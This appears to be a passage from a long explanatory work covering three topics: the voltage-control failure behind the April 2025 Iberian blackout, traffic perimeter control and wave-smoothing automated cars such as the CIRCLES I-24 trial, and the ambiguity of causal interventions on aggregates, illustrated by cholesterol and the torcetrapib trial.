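Two sets of oscillations passed through the grid in the half-hour before the blackout, at 0.63 Hz shortly after 12:03 and at about 0.2 Hz from 12:19. Following an agreed protocol, Spanish and French operators cut exports from Spain to France, changed the setting of a direct-current link between the two countries and switched in extra lines, 11 of them according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). The oscillations died down, but voltages rose, while staying within the operating range.

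*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), which follows the final report closely, explains the side effect. A high-voltage line both supplies and consumes reactive power, and it consumes less when it carries less current. Extra lines and lower exports left more lines lightly loaded, and a lightly loaded line can supply more reactive power than it consumes. The actions that steadied the system-wide swings therefore left less room for voltages to rise.

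The broad indicators showed little sign of danger. In its preliminary account, ENTSO-E (2025) noted that there were no oscillations just before the incident and that system variables were within their normal range. Planning checks had also shown enough generating capacity for the expected demand and a grid that could withstand the loss of any single element, according to Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025), a summary of the factual report. At 12:32:00, voltage on the 400 kV network was below 420 kV, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, which cites the same report. The upper limit in Spain was 435 kV.

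#### Eighty-four seconds

| Time | Local events | System-wide events |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW and voltages climb | No notable oscillations at the start |
| 12:32:57 | Overvoltage protection disconnects 355 MW near Granada | |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | About 1,650 MW more disconnects, first in Badajoz and then in several provinces | |
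| 12:33:19 | Voltage in southern Spain rises sharply | Iberian frequency falls and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | | Alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | | The Iberian system collapses |

Frequency responded to the lost generation, and investigators used it to estimate that the last group of disconnections before 12:33:19 totalled more than 1,100 MW, of which they could identify only 930 MW individually. But frequency did not measure the high voltages that led to those losses. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) places the decisive fall in Iberian frequency 22 seconds after the Granada disconnection and only five seconds before the collapse.

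Voltage on the main network was also an unreliable warning. When protection on its 220 kV side disconnected the Granada transformer, the voltage on the 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, well inside the limit. Albustami and Taha explain that a transformer's ratio takes tens of seconds or more to adjust, so if its setting suits an earlier, lower voltage, the voltage on the plant's side can cross its threshold while the voltage on the network's side still looks acceptable. The panel documented several disconnections of this kind.

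The Granada plants had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, so losing them raised the voltage nearby, and each later disconnection raised it further. In the two-part example, a positive value of a makes the hidden gap grow faster as it gets larger. Here, the same kind of growth took seconds.

#### Reserves that could not act in time

The panel traced the failure to stop the rise to three kinds of equipment:

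- Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, meaning that their reactive power stayed in proportion to their output and did not respond to voltage. By Albustami and Taha's calculation, at a typical setting the 500 MW drop in output removed about 100 megavars of absorption just as the grid needed more.
- Some conventional generators diverged from the reactive power that the rules asked of them, and the rules did not specify how fast they had to respond.
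- Operators connected shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, by hand. About 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest.

In total, 42% of reactor capacity was unused, but the final report concluded that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage.

When frequency falls too far, the grid automatically disconnects customers to bring consumption back towards generation. Iberian frequency reached 48.0 Hz and this load shedding began in both Spain and Portugal, but ENTSO-E says it could not stop the blackout because the underlying problem was overvoltage. Load shedding can push voltages higher, because disconnected customers no longer absorb reactive power and lines that carry less current consume less of it.

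The panel also examined inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning machines, which slows changes in frequency. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (UK Energy Research Centre, 2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that the Iberian grid would have lost synchronism with the European grid "even with significantly higher inertia values". The panel identified ineffective voltage control in Spain as the key phenomenon in the blackout.

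The official scale for grid incidents registered the lost generators and lines, but not the high voltage in Spain that contributed to those losses. According to the part of the final report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), Spanish voltage was more than 10% above its reference value for 16 seconds. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. It did not register the earlier oscillations either.

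Albustami and Taha propose checking each plant's protective relay separately. For every relay, their method calculates the margin between the voltage and the disconnection threshold, then checks whether the next likely event could close it before any control responds. They tested the method on five simulated grids, including one with 2,000 nodes that reproduced the mechanism of the blackout. The method flagged every event that set off a further disconnection within the time the relays take to act. When data for a plant are missing, it classes the plant as uncertain instead of safe. Many plants could be classed this way, since operators often have no measurement of the voltage at the relay.

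## Controlling traffic from the edge of a district and from inside the flow

Engineers can relieve a congested district by limiting how many vehicles enter it or by changing how the vehicles already inside it move. The first approach is called perimeter control, or gating. When the district is too full, signals around its boundary give incoming vehicles less green time.

### Holding the count near its best value

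A vehicle that enters a district stays there until it leaves or parks, so the number inside, n, obeys a conservation law:

rate of change of n = admitted inflow + uncontrolled inflow − outflow(n)

The uncontrolled inflow comes from car parks and from streets without gated signals. Writing outflow as a function of n alone assumes that the district has a reliable MFD and that traffic changes slowly enough to stay close to it.

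Suppose a district's outflow, in vehicles per hour, follows a triangular curve that peaks at 6,000 when 2,000 vehicles are inside:

- outflow = 3 × n, for n up to 2,000
- outflow = 0.75 × (10,000 − n), for n from 2,000 to 10,000

If 5,700 vehicles enter every hour, the number in the district can settle at 1,900, where 5,700 also leave. Inflow and outflow match again at 2,400, but this balance is unstable, because a few extra vehicles slow the others and reduce the outflow. If a burst of arrivals lifts the count to 2,600 and the inflow then returns to 5,700, the district reaches gridlock in just under five hours. Holding the inflow at a fixed rate below the district's capacity therefore doesn't rule out gridlock.

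Feedback can remove the instability. Suppose the signals admit 6,000 − K × (n − 2,000) vehicles per hour and there is no other inflow. When n is above 2,000, the surplus, n − 2,000, changes at an hourly rate of (0.75 − K) times its size, so it shrinks if K is greater than 0.75 per hour. With K at 5 and n at 2,600, the signals admit 3,000 vehicles per hour while 5,550 leave, and the surplus halves about every ten minutes. The engineer needs to know roughly where the curve peaks but does not need to forecast demand.

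Keyvan-Ekbatani, Papageorgiou and Knoop (2014), in a paper on gating traffic before it reaches a district's edge, describe what a practical controller does in each signal cycle:

1. It estimates the number of vehicles on each monitored street from detector occupancy. The estimate is the street's length times its number of lanes times the occupancy, divided by the average vehicle length. A one-lane street of 200 metres with 20% occupancy and five-metre vehicles holds about eight.
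2. It adds up the streets, compares the total with the target and calculates the inflow to allow in the next cycle.
3. It divides that inflow among the gated junctions, within a minimum and maximum for each.
4. It converts each junction's share into a green time.

The calculation in the second step is

new inflow = previous inflow − K₁ × (change in count) + K₂ × (target − count)

With K₁ at 5 and K₂ at 1 per hour, a rise from 2,050 to 2,100 vehicles would lower the admitted inflow from 6,000 to 5,650 per hour. The K₁ term reacts to a rising count, even one still below the target. The K₂ term keeps adjusting the inflow until the count matches the target. When the count is far below the target, the signals run their ordinary timings.

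Streets at the boundary may have no room for the queue. Keyvan-Ekbatani and colleagues therefore simulated gating in Chania, Greece, with four of the seven gated junctions beyond the boundary. Vehicles released there take time to reach the district, so the controller needs different values of K₁ and K₂ to stay stable. With suitable values, mean speed and travel time across the simulated network improved. Gating further out also delays some drivers who are not heading for the district.

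### When a district has more than one centre

Suppose the district above consists of two equal halves, each with a maximum outflow of 3,000 vehicles per hour, reached when it contains 1,000 vehicles. Each driver visits only one half, and 80% are heading for the eastern one. A controller that holds the total at 2,000 ends up with 1,800 vehicles in the east and 200 in the west. The total is on target, but only 3,000 vehicles leave per hour, half of what the district-wide curve predicts.

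Lowering the target to 1,250 would raise the outflow to 3,750, because the eastern half would then hold 1,000 vehicles. The best target therefore depends on where drivers are going. Separate gates would raise the outflow further. If 7,500 drivers arrive per hour, the gates could admit 3,000 to the east and all 1,500 who want to go west.

*Feedback Perimeter Control for Multi-region Large-scale Congested Networks* (Aboudolas and Geroliminis, 2013) simulates traffic in downtown San Francisco. The study divided about 400 road links into three regions, chosen so that density varied little within each. One region became congested at 10:30, the next at 10:45 and the last at 11:00. The curve for the whole network showed congestion only at 10:45, 15 minutes after the first region became congested.

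Aboudolas and Geroliminis's controller gives each of three regions its own target. Every three minutes it adjusts the flow into each region, both from outside the network and from the other two regions, through signals at 25 intersections. Compared with fixed signal timings, it cut the total time that vehicles spent in the network by 11.7%, but it lengthened the queue outside by 8.6%. Counting the time spent waiting in that queue reduced the saving to 5.7% and the gain in mean speed from 15.4% to 8%. Measuring only inside the network therefore overstates the benefit of any controller that moves queues outside it.

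These figures do not show how much the division into regions helped, because they come from a comparison with no perimeter control. A fairer test would also include a controller with a single target.

### Planning with totals and evening out the parts

Ramezani, Haddad and Geroliminis (2015) made a comparison of this kind in *Dynamics of heterogeneity in urban networks*. Their simulated city has a centre of seven subregions and a periphery of twelve. Drivers can choose their route through the subregions, and fewer vehicles can enter a nearly full subregion from its neighbours.

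The controller works at two levels. The upper level uses only regional totals and a measure of how unevenly vehicles are spread within each region. It predicts traffic 20 steps ahead and, to minimize total delay, chooses what share of the waiting vehicles to let through in each direction between the centre and the periphery. It then applies the first step of the plan and repeats the calculation with new measurements.

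The lower level distributes that flow along the boundary. It gives each subregion a target, which is the region's predicted total divided by the number of subregions. For each crossing it then calculates

new share = previous share + K₁ × (target − count at destination) − K₂ × (target − count at origin)

A crossing opens wider if the subregion it leads into is emptier than its target or the subregion it leads out of is fuller than its target. The average share across the boundary must stay within 0.2 of the value set at the upper level.

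Ramezani and colleagues tested the two levels separately and together. The basic planner in the table uses one fixed curve for each region, regardless of how unevenly vehicles are spread. The improved planner forecasts less flow when the spread is uneven. In the high-demand case, 10% more drivers travel from the periphery to the centre.

| Control | Delay, medium demand (thousand vehicle-hours) | Delay, high demand (thousand vehicle-hours) |
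|---|---|---|
| None | 297 | 335 |
| Basic planner | 159 | 258 |
| Improved planner | 152 | 245 |
| Basic planner with lower level | 151 | 236 |
| Improved planner with lower level | 144 | 177 |

The basic planner, which uses only regional totals, nearly halves the delay at medium demand. Adding both the better forecast and the lower level reduces the remaining delay by 9.7%. At high demand, the better forecast alone reduces it by 5.3% and the lower level alone by 8.5%, but the two together reduce it by 31.6%.

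The gain is so large at high demand because the full controller prevents a pocket of gridlock. With the improved planner alone, all three crossings from the periphery into one subregion of the centre admitted the same share of traffic. That subregion jammed completely and stayed jammed until the end of the simulation. The full controller's lower level gave each crossing a different share, and every subregion in the centre cleared.

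Evening out density was useful only as a way to reduce delay. When Ramezani and colleagues let the lower level ignore the planner's choice, density became more even but total delay rose. The gates also could not act directly on one central subregion, because it does not touch the boundary, and its vehicle count stayed further from the others.

Traffic is probably easier to control in the simulated city than it would be on real streets. All 19 subregions follow the same curve, based on Yokohama's, so the model can represent gridlock on a few streets within a subregion only as part of that curve.

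*A Multi-scale Perimeter Control and Route Guidance System for Large-scale Road Networks* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds route guidance, which can influence traffic inside a region. The upper level of the system sets how many vehicles should travel through each sequence of regions. Many combinations of routes produce the same flows between regions, and the lower level selects one that keeps density even within each region. Some drivers get a slightly slower route as a result. In a case study, the system controlled the regional totals better than the benchmark methods and raised throughput.

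### Signals that respond only to their own queues

Max pressure control sets each traffic signal from local queues rather than a district-wide number. For each movement from one street to another, it subtracts the queue on the outgoing street from the queue on the incoming street and multiplies the difference by the rate at which vehicles can cross. The result is the movement's pressure, and the signal gives green to the combination of movements with the highest total pressure.

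Suppose a northbound queue of 20 vehicles leads to a street that already holds 18, and an eastbound queue of 12 leads to a street that holds 2. If both queues can discharge at the same rate, the eastbound queue gets the green light, because it has 10 more vehicles than the street ahead of it, while the northbound queue has only 2 more. A signal based only on incoming queues would send the northbound vehicles into a street that is nearly full.

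Theorists have proved that max pressure keeps queues from growing without limit whenever some signal plan can. The original proof assumes that each street can hold a queue of any length, but real streets fill up and block the intersections behind them. The guarantee is therefore weakest in heavy congestion, where perimeter control is most useful. Max pressure also needs queue measurements at every intersection it controls, which makes it expensive to install across a city.

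Max pressure spreads vehicles out but does not limit how many enter the district, so it can be combined with perimeter control, which limits the total but does not determine where the vehicles go. In simulations of a large network under moderate and heavy demand, the combination did better than either method alone in almost every case.

Local control can also make the district-wide count more useful for gating. *Combination of traffic-responsive and gating control in urban networks* explains that signals which adapt to traffic make the relationship between density and flow more reproducible, so a gating controller can rely on it. In the Chania simulation, delays fell considerably when gating was combined with two kinds of adaptive signals.

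### Evidence from real streets

All the gains reported so far come from simulations, and they can't be ranked against each other because the networks, demand levels and baselines differ.

Zurich has used perimeter control for years. According to Gizmodo's *Zurich Installed 4,500 Street Sensors to Count Every Car in the City*, the system keeps vehicles out of the centre until congestion subsides. Detector data on speeds and congestion inside and around the controlled area suggest that it works well. A trial that switched the control on and off on comparable days would give stronger evidence, because the centre and its surroundings differ in other ways.

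Zurich's controller also relies mainly on measurements of flow, while most academic designs use density or the number of vehicles. Flow is in theory a worse signal because the same flow can occur at two different vehicle counts. In the example district, outflow is 5,700 vehicles per hour with either 1,900 or 2,400 vehicles inside, and only the higher count calls for letting fewer vehicles in. Zurich's apparent success suggests that a controller can work without measuring density or vehicle count, perhaps because it acts before traffic passes the peak of the curve.

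iMOVE's *Modelling perimeter controls* describes a project to simulate gating in Perth, Australia, in more detail. A street trial would follow only if the estimated benefits justify it.

### Waves at a constant density

Limiting entry can't prevent every kind of congestion. When researchers in Arizona repeated a well-known experiment, 22 drivers started evenly spaced and at similar speeds on a 260-metre circular track. The track had no bottleneck, and no vehicle could enter or leave, so the mean density stayed constant. Stop-and-go waves still soon appeared, in which each driver in turn braked and then accelerated again.

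Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, give a simple model of how this happens. Each driver has a preferred speed V that rises with the gap to the car ahead, and the driver's acceleration is

b × [V(gap) − own speed] + a × (speed of car ahead − own speed) / gap²

Equal gaps and equal speeds are always an equilibrium. In a long line of such cars, a standard stability calculation shows that small disturbances die out only if

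rate at which V rises with the gap < b/2 + a/gap²

The left side measures how much drivers change their preferred speed when the gap changes, and the right side measures how quickly they adjust their actual speed. If they adjust too slowly, each driver brakes harder than the one ahead, and the disturbance grows as it passes back along the line of cars.

*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) reports that in one run, after a wave formed, fuel consumption was 63.8% higher than before and 18.8% fewer vehicles passed a given point per hour, although the mean density was the same. The experimenters then switched on a controller in a single car, and the standard deviation of speed fell by 54.7%. The first wave disappeared, but another formed while the controller was running.

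In a run that Piccoli describes, one controlled car removed the wave completely. Fuel consumption fell by 43%, and braking events in which a car lost more than 1 m/s within a second fell by 98%. The wave returned after a human driver took back control, which is good evidence that the controlled car, and not some gradual change in the other drivers, had kept traffic smooth.

The controlled car acts as a moving buffer by driving close to the average speed of traffic. It lets a gap open when the car ahead accelerates and uses up that gap when the car ahead brakes, so the drivers behind follow a steady car. In a small ring of identical vehicles, this steadier driving affects every driver, because the last car in the line is also just ahead of the controlled car. But an open highway has several lanes and no closed loop, and new waves keep arriving from further ahead.

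### One hundred cars on Interstate 24

The CIRCLES consortium, a group of American universities working with car makers and the Tennessee Department of Transportation, tested the idea near Nashville. According to Vanderbilt University's *Circles Consortium concluded 5-day open-track study using I-24 Motion Testbed*, the experiment ran from 14 to 18 November 2022. The consortium aimed to reduce the fuel consumption of all traffic on the highway by controlling a small number of vehicles.

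Lee, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*, describe a control system with two levels, much like the two-level control of a city:

- A central speed planner combined commercial traffic data with reports that the test cars sent every second. The commercial data were about three minutes old and averaged over all lanes on stretches of roughly half a mile. From these sources, the planner estimated conditions ahead and sent target speeds to the cars.
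- A controller in each car combined the target speed with its own measurements, including whether there was a vehicle ahead. In most of the cars it acted by electronically pressing the cruise-control buttons.

More than 150 drivers took turns in the 100 cars, on two partly overlapping routes. The organizers had considered a single route but expected it to cause queues at one of the exits. Along about four miles of the highway, 276 cameras recorded the path of every vehicle. The planners expected test cars to make up 1–3% of the traffic.

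#### The effect of one car

Hayat and colleagues analysed one controlled car during the morning rush on 16 November. They compared the speeds of vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead of it, which it could not have affected, with the speeds of those behind it in the same lane.

| Vehicles included behind the car | Change in speed variance compared with vehicles ahead |
|---|---|
| Up to 200 m | −58% |
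| Up to 400 m | −52% |
| Up to 600 m | −52% |
| Up to 800 m | −41% |
| Up to 1,000 m | −22% |
| Up to 1,200 m | −11% |
| Up to 1,400 m | +5% |

The car clearly calmed the traffic just behind it, while the wave continued through a lane without a test car at the same place and time. But oscillations reappeared about 600 metres back, and the advantage had vanished by 1,400 metres. The effect was also smaller than in the ring experiment, since a 52% fall in variance is a fall of about 31% in standard deviation, compared with 54.7% on the ring. The result concerns a single wave, so it does not establish the typical effect of such a car.

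If one car calms traffic along 600 metres of one lane, covering all four lanes of the 9.3 km test section would take about 62 evenly spaced cars, all with their controllers on. The fleet had 100 cars, but they spent part of each circuit outside the section, and their controllers were often off.

#### The effect on total traffic

Lee and colleagues report that controllers were active 38% of the time on 16 November and 78% on 17 November. They attribute the increase to drivers growing more comfortable with the system and to more reliable communication. The fleet did not smooth out all the waves, as they had expected with so few controlled cars.

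Some observations suggest that the controllers weakened traffic waves and reduced fuel use. On 16 November, one wave weakened as two cars with active controllers passed through it, grew as four cars with inactive controllers did, and weakened again when several active ones arrived. Around 8:25 that morning, a large area of high fuel consumption coincided with a group of cars whose controllers were all off. The next day had no such group and no area of high consumption as large.

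Congestion may have caused the controllers to be inactive, rather than the reverse. In the car that Hayat and colleagues studied, the driver could first engage the controller only above 20 miles per hour, and hard braking by the vehicle ahead could switch it off. If the other cars had similar limits, controllers would tend to be off wherever traffic was already at its worst. The two days may also have differed in demand and other ways. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to switch controllers on and off at random or compare many similar days.

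Lee and colleagues say only that the cars "may still have had some positive contribution" to overall fuel efficiency. They do not estimate the fuel saved across all traffic or any increase in the number of vehicles the highway carried. Higher throughput was not always a goal. When they chose controllers in simulation, the ideal in stop-and-go waves was to save fuel and leave throughput unchanged. *Design, Preparation, and Execution of the 100-AV Field Test for the CIRCLES Consortium* (2025) presents the experiment mainly as a demonstration and a guide to running large tests in live traffic.

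The cameras have since made it possible to estimate the most that smoothing could save. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) does this using more than 500,000 vehicle paths recorded on the same highway on mornings between May and July 2024. Another road test would be needed to measure how much of that saving a fleet of controlled cars would achieve.

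## Why the same change in an aggregate can have different effects

On the two roads, adding the same number of vehicles could raise or lower the mean flow, depending on which road they entered. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, call this kind of change ambiguous because it sets the value of an aggregate without specifying the values of its parts, which have different effects. Their example is total cholesterol, treated as the sum of LDL and HDL. LDL promotes heart disease, and they assume that HDL prevents it.

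Suppose a person's risk of heart disease, in arbitrary units, is

risk = 2 × LDL − HDL

A doctor who wants to cut the total by 10 units could do so in any of these ways:

| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| 0 | −10 | −10 | +10 |
| −20 | +10 | −10 | −50 |
| +10 | −20 | −10 | +40 |

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) describes experiments in which medical researchers used diets to change total cholesterol. Some researchers found that a higher total reduced heart disease, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein and colleagues attribute the conflict to the diets raising different kinds of cholesterol.

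### Why the total can still predict risk

Total cholesterol can predict risk well even though it is a poor guide to treatment. Suppose each unit of LDL adds 2 units of risk and each unit of HDL removes 1, and the two vary independently in a population, with standard deviations of 30 and 10 units. LDL then has nine times the variance of HDL, so someone whose total is 10 units above average will have, on average, 9 more units of LDL and 1 more of HDL. Their risk will be, on average, 18 − 1 = 17 units higher. The total alone explains about 78% of the variation in risk.

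That forecast holds as long as the usual mix of LDL and HDL persists. A drug that acts only on HDL changes that mix, so the 17 units can't be used to predict its effect.

Spirtes and Scheines use a simpler version in which each kind of cholesterol is either high or low. They assume that 40% of people have high LDL and, independently, 20% have high HDL, which determines the share of the population in each row.

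| LDL | HDL | Total | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| Low | High | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Among people who already have a medium total, 61% get heart disease, so 61% is the right forecast for someone picked at random from that group. But a treatment that moves a patient to a medium total leaves them with a risk of either 10% or 80%.

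A randomized trial would not reveal the ambiguity. If the trial's drug happened to raise HDL and keep LDL low, researchers would correctly find a risk of 10%, but doctors could not tell from the results that another drug could produce the same total cholesterol with a risk of 80%. Spirtes and Scheines would prefer that an analyst give the whole range of possible risks, assign probabilities to the possible methods, or answer "can't tell".

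Whether a change in the total has an ambiguous effect also depends on the outcome. In another version of the example, only the total matters for heart disease, and a medium total gives a 30% risk however a patient reaches it. But high HDL also causes a second disease, which affects 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of the rest, so the effect of setting the total to medium is still ambiguous for that disease.

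### When an aggregate can serve as a cause

Rubenstein and colleagues give a condition under which a model of aggregates can stand in for a model of the parts. Take any permitted change to the parts. There are two ways to work out what it does to the aggregates:

1. Apply the change to the parts, let the detailed model respond, and then compute the aggregates.
2. Translate the change into a change in the aggregates, and let the simpler model respond.

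The two routes must give the same probabilities for every permitted change. So if several changes to the parts count as the same change in one aggregate, they must all have the same effect on the other aggregates. Rubenstein and colleagues also require that if one change can build on another in the detailed model, the same holds in the simpler one.

They prove that averages meet this condition in a linear system if each input has the same total effect on the outputs. Suppose a dollar of advertising in one town adds $3 to sales there and $1 in a neighbouring town, while a dollar spent in the neighbouring town adds $4 there and nothing in the first. Every dollar adds $4 in total, so average spending determines the effect on average sales, however the company divides the money. Total cholesterol doesn't meet the condition, because a unit of LDL adds 2 to risk and a unit of HDL subtracts 1. The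 average density of the two roads meets it as long as both roads stay below 30 vehicles per km.

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, object that this condition can be too easy to meet. If the only permitted action is to do nothing, and each model has only one possible outcome, two unrelated models can each count as a summary of the other. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the models to agree in all circumstances, not only under one convenient set of probabilities. They also use the definition of the aggregate to determine which high-level change corresponds to each low-level change, so modellers can't choose whichever match suits them. The strictest versions of their condition cover every change that someone could conceivably make to the aggregates.

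In one example, a campaign can run either or both of two advertisements to influence 99 voters in three groups of 33. Each advertisement changes the chance of a yes vote equally for everyone in a group. A model with one vote count per group gives the right probabilities for the effect of the advertisements, but only because the campaign cannot change one particular person's vote, which would not correspond to any single change in a group's count.

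### How adding things up can look like confounding

Confounding usually means that a third factor influences both a supposed cause and its outcome, so the association between them differs from the effect of changing the cause. *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* (Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2024) shows that aggregation can produce the same mismatch without such a factor.

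Suppose two identical shops each sell one product for $10 and another for $2. Sales of the two products vary independently and by equal amounts, and both owners want to know how total revenue depends on the total number of items sold. In past records, a week with 100 extra sales typically has 50 more of each product, and therefore $600 more revenue.

The first owner tests this by setting the total and choosing the mix of products at random from the mixes that normally occur at that total. Each extra 100 sales brings in $600 on average, which matches the records. The second owner leaves sales of the $10 product alone and advertises the $2 product until the total reaches its target. Each extra 100 sales brings in $200. An analyst who compared this result with the records would suspect a hidden common cause, though the two products' sales and prices fully determine revenue in both shops.

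Conversely, Zhu and colleagues prove that a relationship can look unconfounded in the aggregates even when there is confounding among the parts, if the prices differ enough and the owner chooses a suitable mix. So even if an observed trend agrees with an experiment on the aggregate, the parts may still be confounded.

Dong argues in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* that problems of this kind come from a badly chosen variable, and that calling them confounding encourages the wrong remedy, which is to hold the suspected confounder fixed. If an analyst holds sales of the $10 product fixed, any change in the total must come from the $2 product, so the analyst is now studying that product instead of the total. The disagreement is mostly about whether to call the problem confounding. On either account, the second owner needs separate figures for the two products.

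Aggregates can also make cause and effect appear reversed. Suppose HDL causes one disease, LDL causes another, and the two diseases are unrelated in the whole population. Among people with a medium total in the table above, anyone with high HDL must have low LDL, so people with the first disease are less likely to have the second. This is another case of Simpson's paradox. *Variable Definition and Independent Components* (Casini, Moneta and Capasso, 2021) shows that standard methods for finding causes in data would treat this pattern as evidence that the diseases affect total cholesterol.

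### Fixing the method

An intervention on an aggregate can still be meaningful if everyone knows how it will be carried out. If a clinic always lowers total cholesterol with the same drug at the same dose, a trial of that drug can measure the effect. But the result gives no reason to expect the same effect from another drug that lowers total cholesterol by the same amount.

Knowing how often people use each method is also enough to forecast an average. Suppose half of all clinics cut the total by 10 units by lowering LDL and half by lowering HDL. Under the formula above, risk falls by 5 units on average, although each patient's risk either falls by 20 or rises by 10. If three quarters of clinics use the HDL method instead, the same 10-unit cut raises average risk by 2.5 units. A health ministry could use the average to plan hospital beds while the mix of methods stays stable, but a patient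 would need to know which method their clinic uses to predict their own risk.

Often nobody knows the mix of low-level changes behind a change in the aggregate. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) proposes ways to measure how far a high-level model departs from a detailed one, and Zhu and colleagues point out that these measures require weights for the possible low-level changes. Experts are unlikely to agree on the weights when a system has thousands of parts. A mix of methods for setting the aggregate may also produce the intended value only on average, not in each case.

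Zhu and colleagues propose a default they call the natural macro-intervention. It sets the aggregate to the desired value and gives the parts the distribution they have when the aggregate takes that value without intervention. The first shop owner did this. If nothing confounds the relationship among the parts, the effect of the intervention matches the association in past data, and the analyst can calculate it without a detailed causal model. For cholesterol, a simple version would lower everyone's LDL by 9 units and HDL by 1, cutting risk by the 17 units expected from past data.

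This makes the question precise, but the answer may not be the one a decision-maker needs. Suppose the shops normally sell three of the $10 product for every one of the $2 product, and an owner expands into another country where customers buy in the same proportions. That is an equally sensible way to raise total sales, and it has a third effect:

| How the shop sells 100 more items | Extra $10 items | Extra $2 items | Extra revenue |
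|---|---|---|---|
| Natural macro-intervention | 50 | 50 | $600 |
| Advertising the cheaper product | 0 | 100 | $200 |
| Expanding to a similar country | 75 | 25 | $800 |

The natural version can also be hard to carry out. A retailer with thousands of products would have to draw a sales target for each one at random and meet it. The right mix changes whenever the population does, including when people change their behaviour in response to a policy.

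Zhu and colleagues note that the microstates of a gas at equilibrium have the same distribution whether someone has set the volume or merely observed it, so physicists can speak of the effect of changing the volume without specifying what each molecule does. But if a drug changes the proportions of LDL and HDL, no comparable process restores them while the patient keeps taking it.

Dong advises judging how much the ambiguity matters for the outcome in question. Aggregates are often easier to measure than their parts and apply more widely. If LDL and HDL raised risk by 2.0 and 1.9 per unit, cutting total cholesterol by 10 units would lower risk by 19 to 20 as long as neither kind rose. Doctors would then have little reason to measure them separately. Restricting the setting can also help. Dong suggests that biodiversity may count as a cause of an ecosystem's stability when the comparison covers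 only ecosystems whose species interact in similar ways.

### What happened when drugs raised HDL

Splitting total cholesterol into LDL and HDL removes one ambiguity, but we still have to assume that each has a definite effect. The evidence for HDL looked strong at first. Across many populations, people with more HDL cholesterol had less heart disease, even among those taking statins, the standard drugs for lowering LDL.

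Genetic studies offered a way to test whether HDL itself was protective. People inherit their gene variants more or less at random, so a variant that raises HDL works somewhat like a lifelong trial. According to *High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox*, Voight and colleagues compared 20,913 people who had had heart attacks with 95,407 who had not, looking at one such variant in a gene called LIPG. They tested a score built from 14 other common variants on a smaller set of people. *CANHEART*, an article on HDL as a risk factor, gives the results:

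| Genetic difference | Expected change in odds of heart attack | Change found (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LIPG variant that raises HDL | −13% | −1% (−12% to +11%) |
| HDL higher by one standard deviation | −38% | −7% (−32% to +26%) |
| LDL higher by one standard deviation | +54% | +113% (+69% to +169%) |

The genetic evidence supports LDL as a cause of heart attacks. For HDL, it rules out a benefit as large as population studies suggested, but the interval for the score is wide enough to include a moderate one. The LIPG variant is also a less clean test of HDL's effect than it first seemed. With much more data, *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins* found that reduced LIPG function is associated with higher triglycerides, another kind of fat in the blood, which might cancel part of any benefit from HDL.

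#### The torcetrapib trial

Meanwhile, drug companies developed drugs that block CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles, including LDL. Blocking it can therefore raise HDL and lower LDL. Under the formula above, both changes should reduce risk.

Torcetrapib was the first of these drugs to reach a large outcome trial. The ILLUMINATE trial randomly assigned 15,067 patients with cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes to take torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone (Brody, Sitlani and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data*). The investigators planned to follow them for about four and a half years, but the trial ended in December 2006, after a median follow-up of 550 days, because patients on torcetrapib were doing worse.

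With torcetrapib, HDL rose by 72%, from 49 to 83 mg/dL on average, and LDL fell by 25%. Yet the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher with the drug than without it, and the death rate was 58% higher. *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics* reports absolute increases of 1.2 percentage points for cardiovascular events and 0.4 for deaths.

These results do not show that raising HDL is harmful, because torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt and lose potassium. The drug's other effects are a separate problem from the ambiguity of an aggregate. Even if HDL had one definite effect on the heart, a drug that also affected the heart in another way would give a misleading estimate of HDL's effect.

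The evidence on how much harm the side effects did is mixed. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more had a lower death rate. But patients on torcetrapib whose potassium fell further were more likely to die, which is consistent with an effect of aldosterone. Neither comparison is between randomly assigned groups, so both are weak evidence.

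Brody and colleagues looked for the mechanism in blood samples from the trial. Torcetrapib had changed the levels of 200 proteins within three months. After they set aside proteins that respond to blood fats, genetic data linked changes in four of the others to higher blood pressure, one of the harms seen in the trial. Genetic studies of CETP alone had not predicted any of torcetrapib's harms, which suggests that the harms came from the drug itself rather than from blocking CETP.

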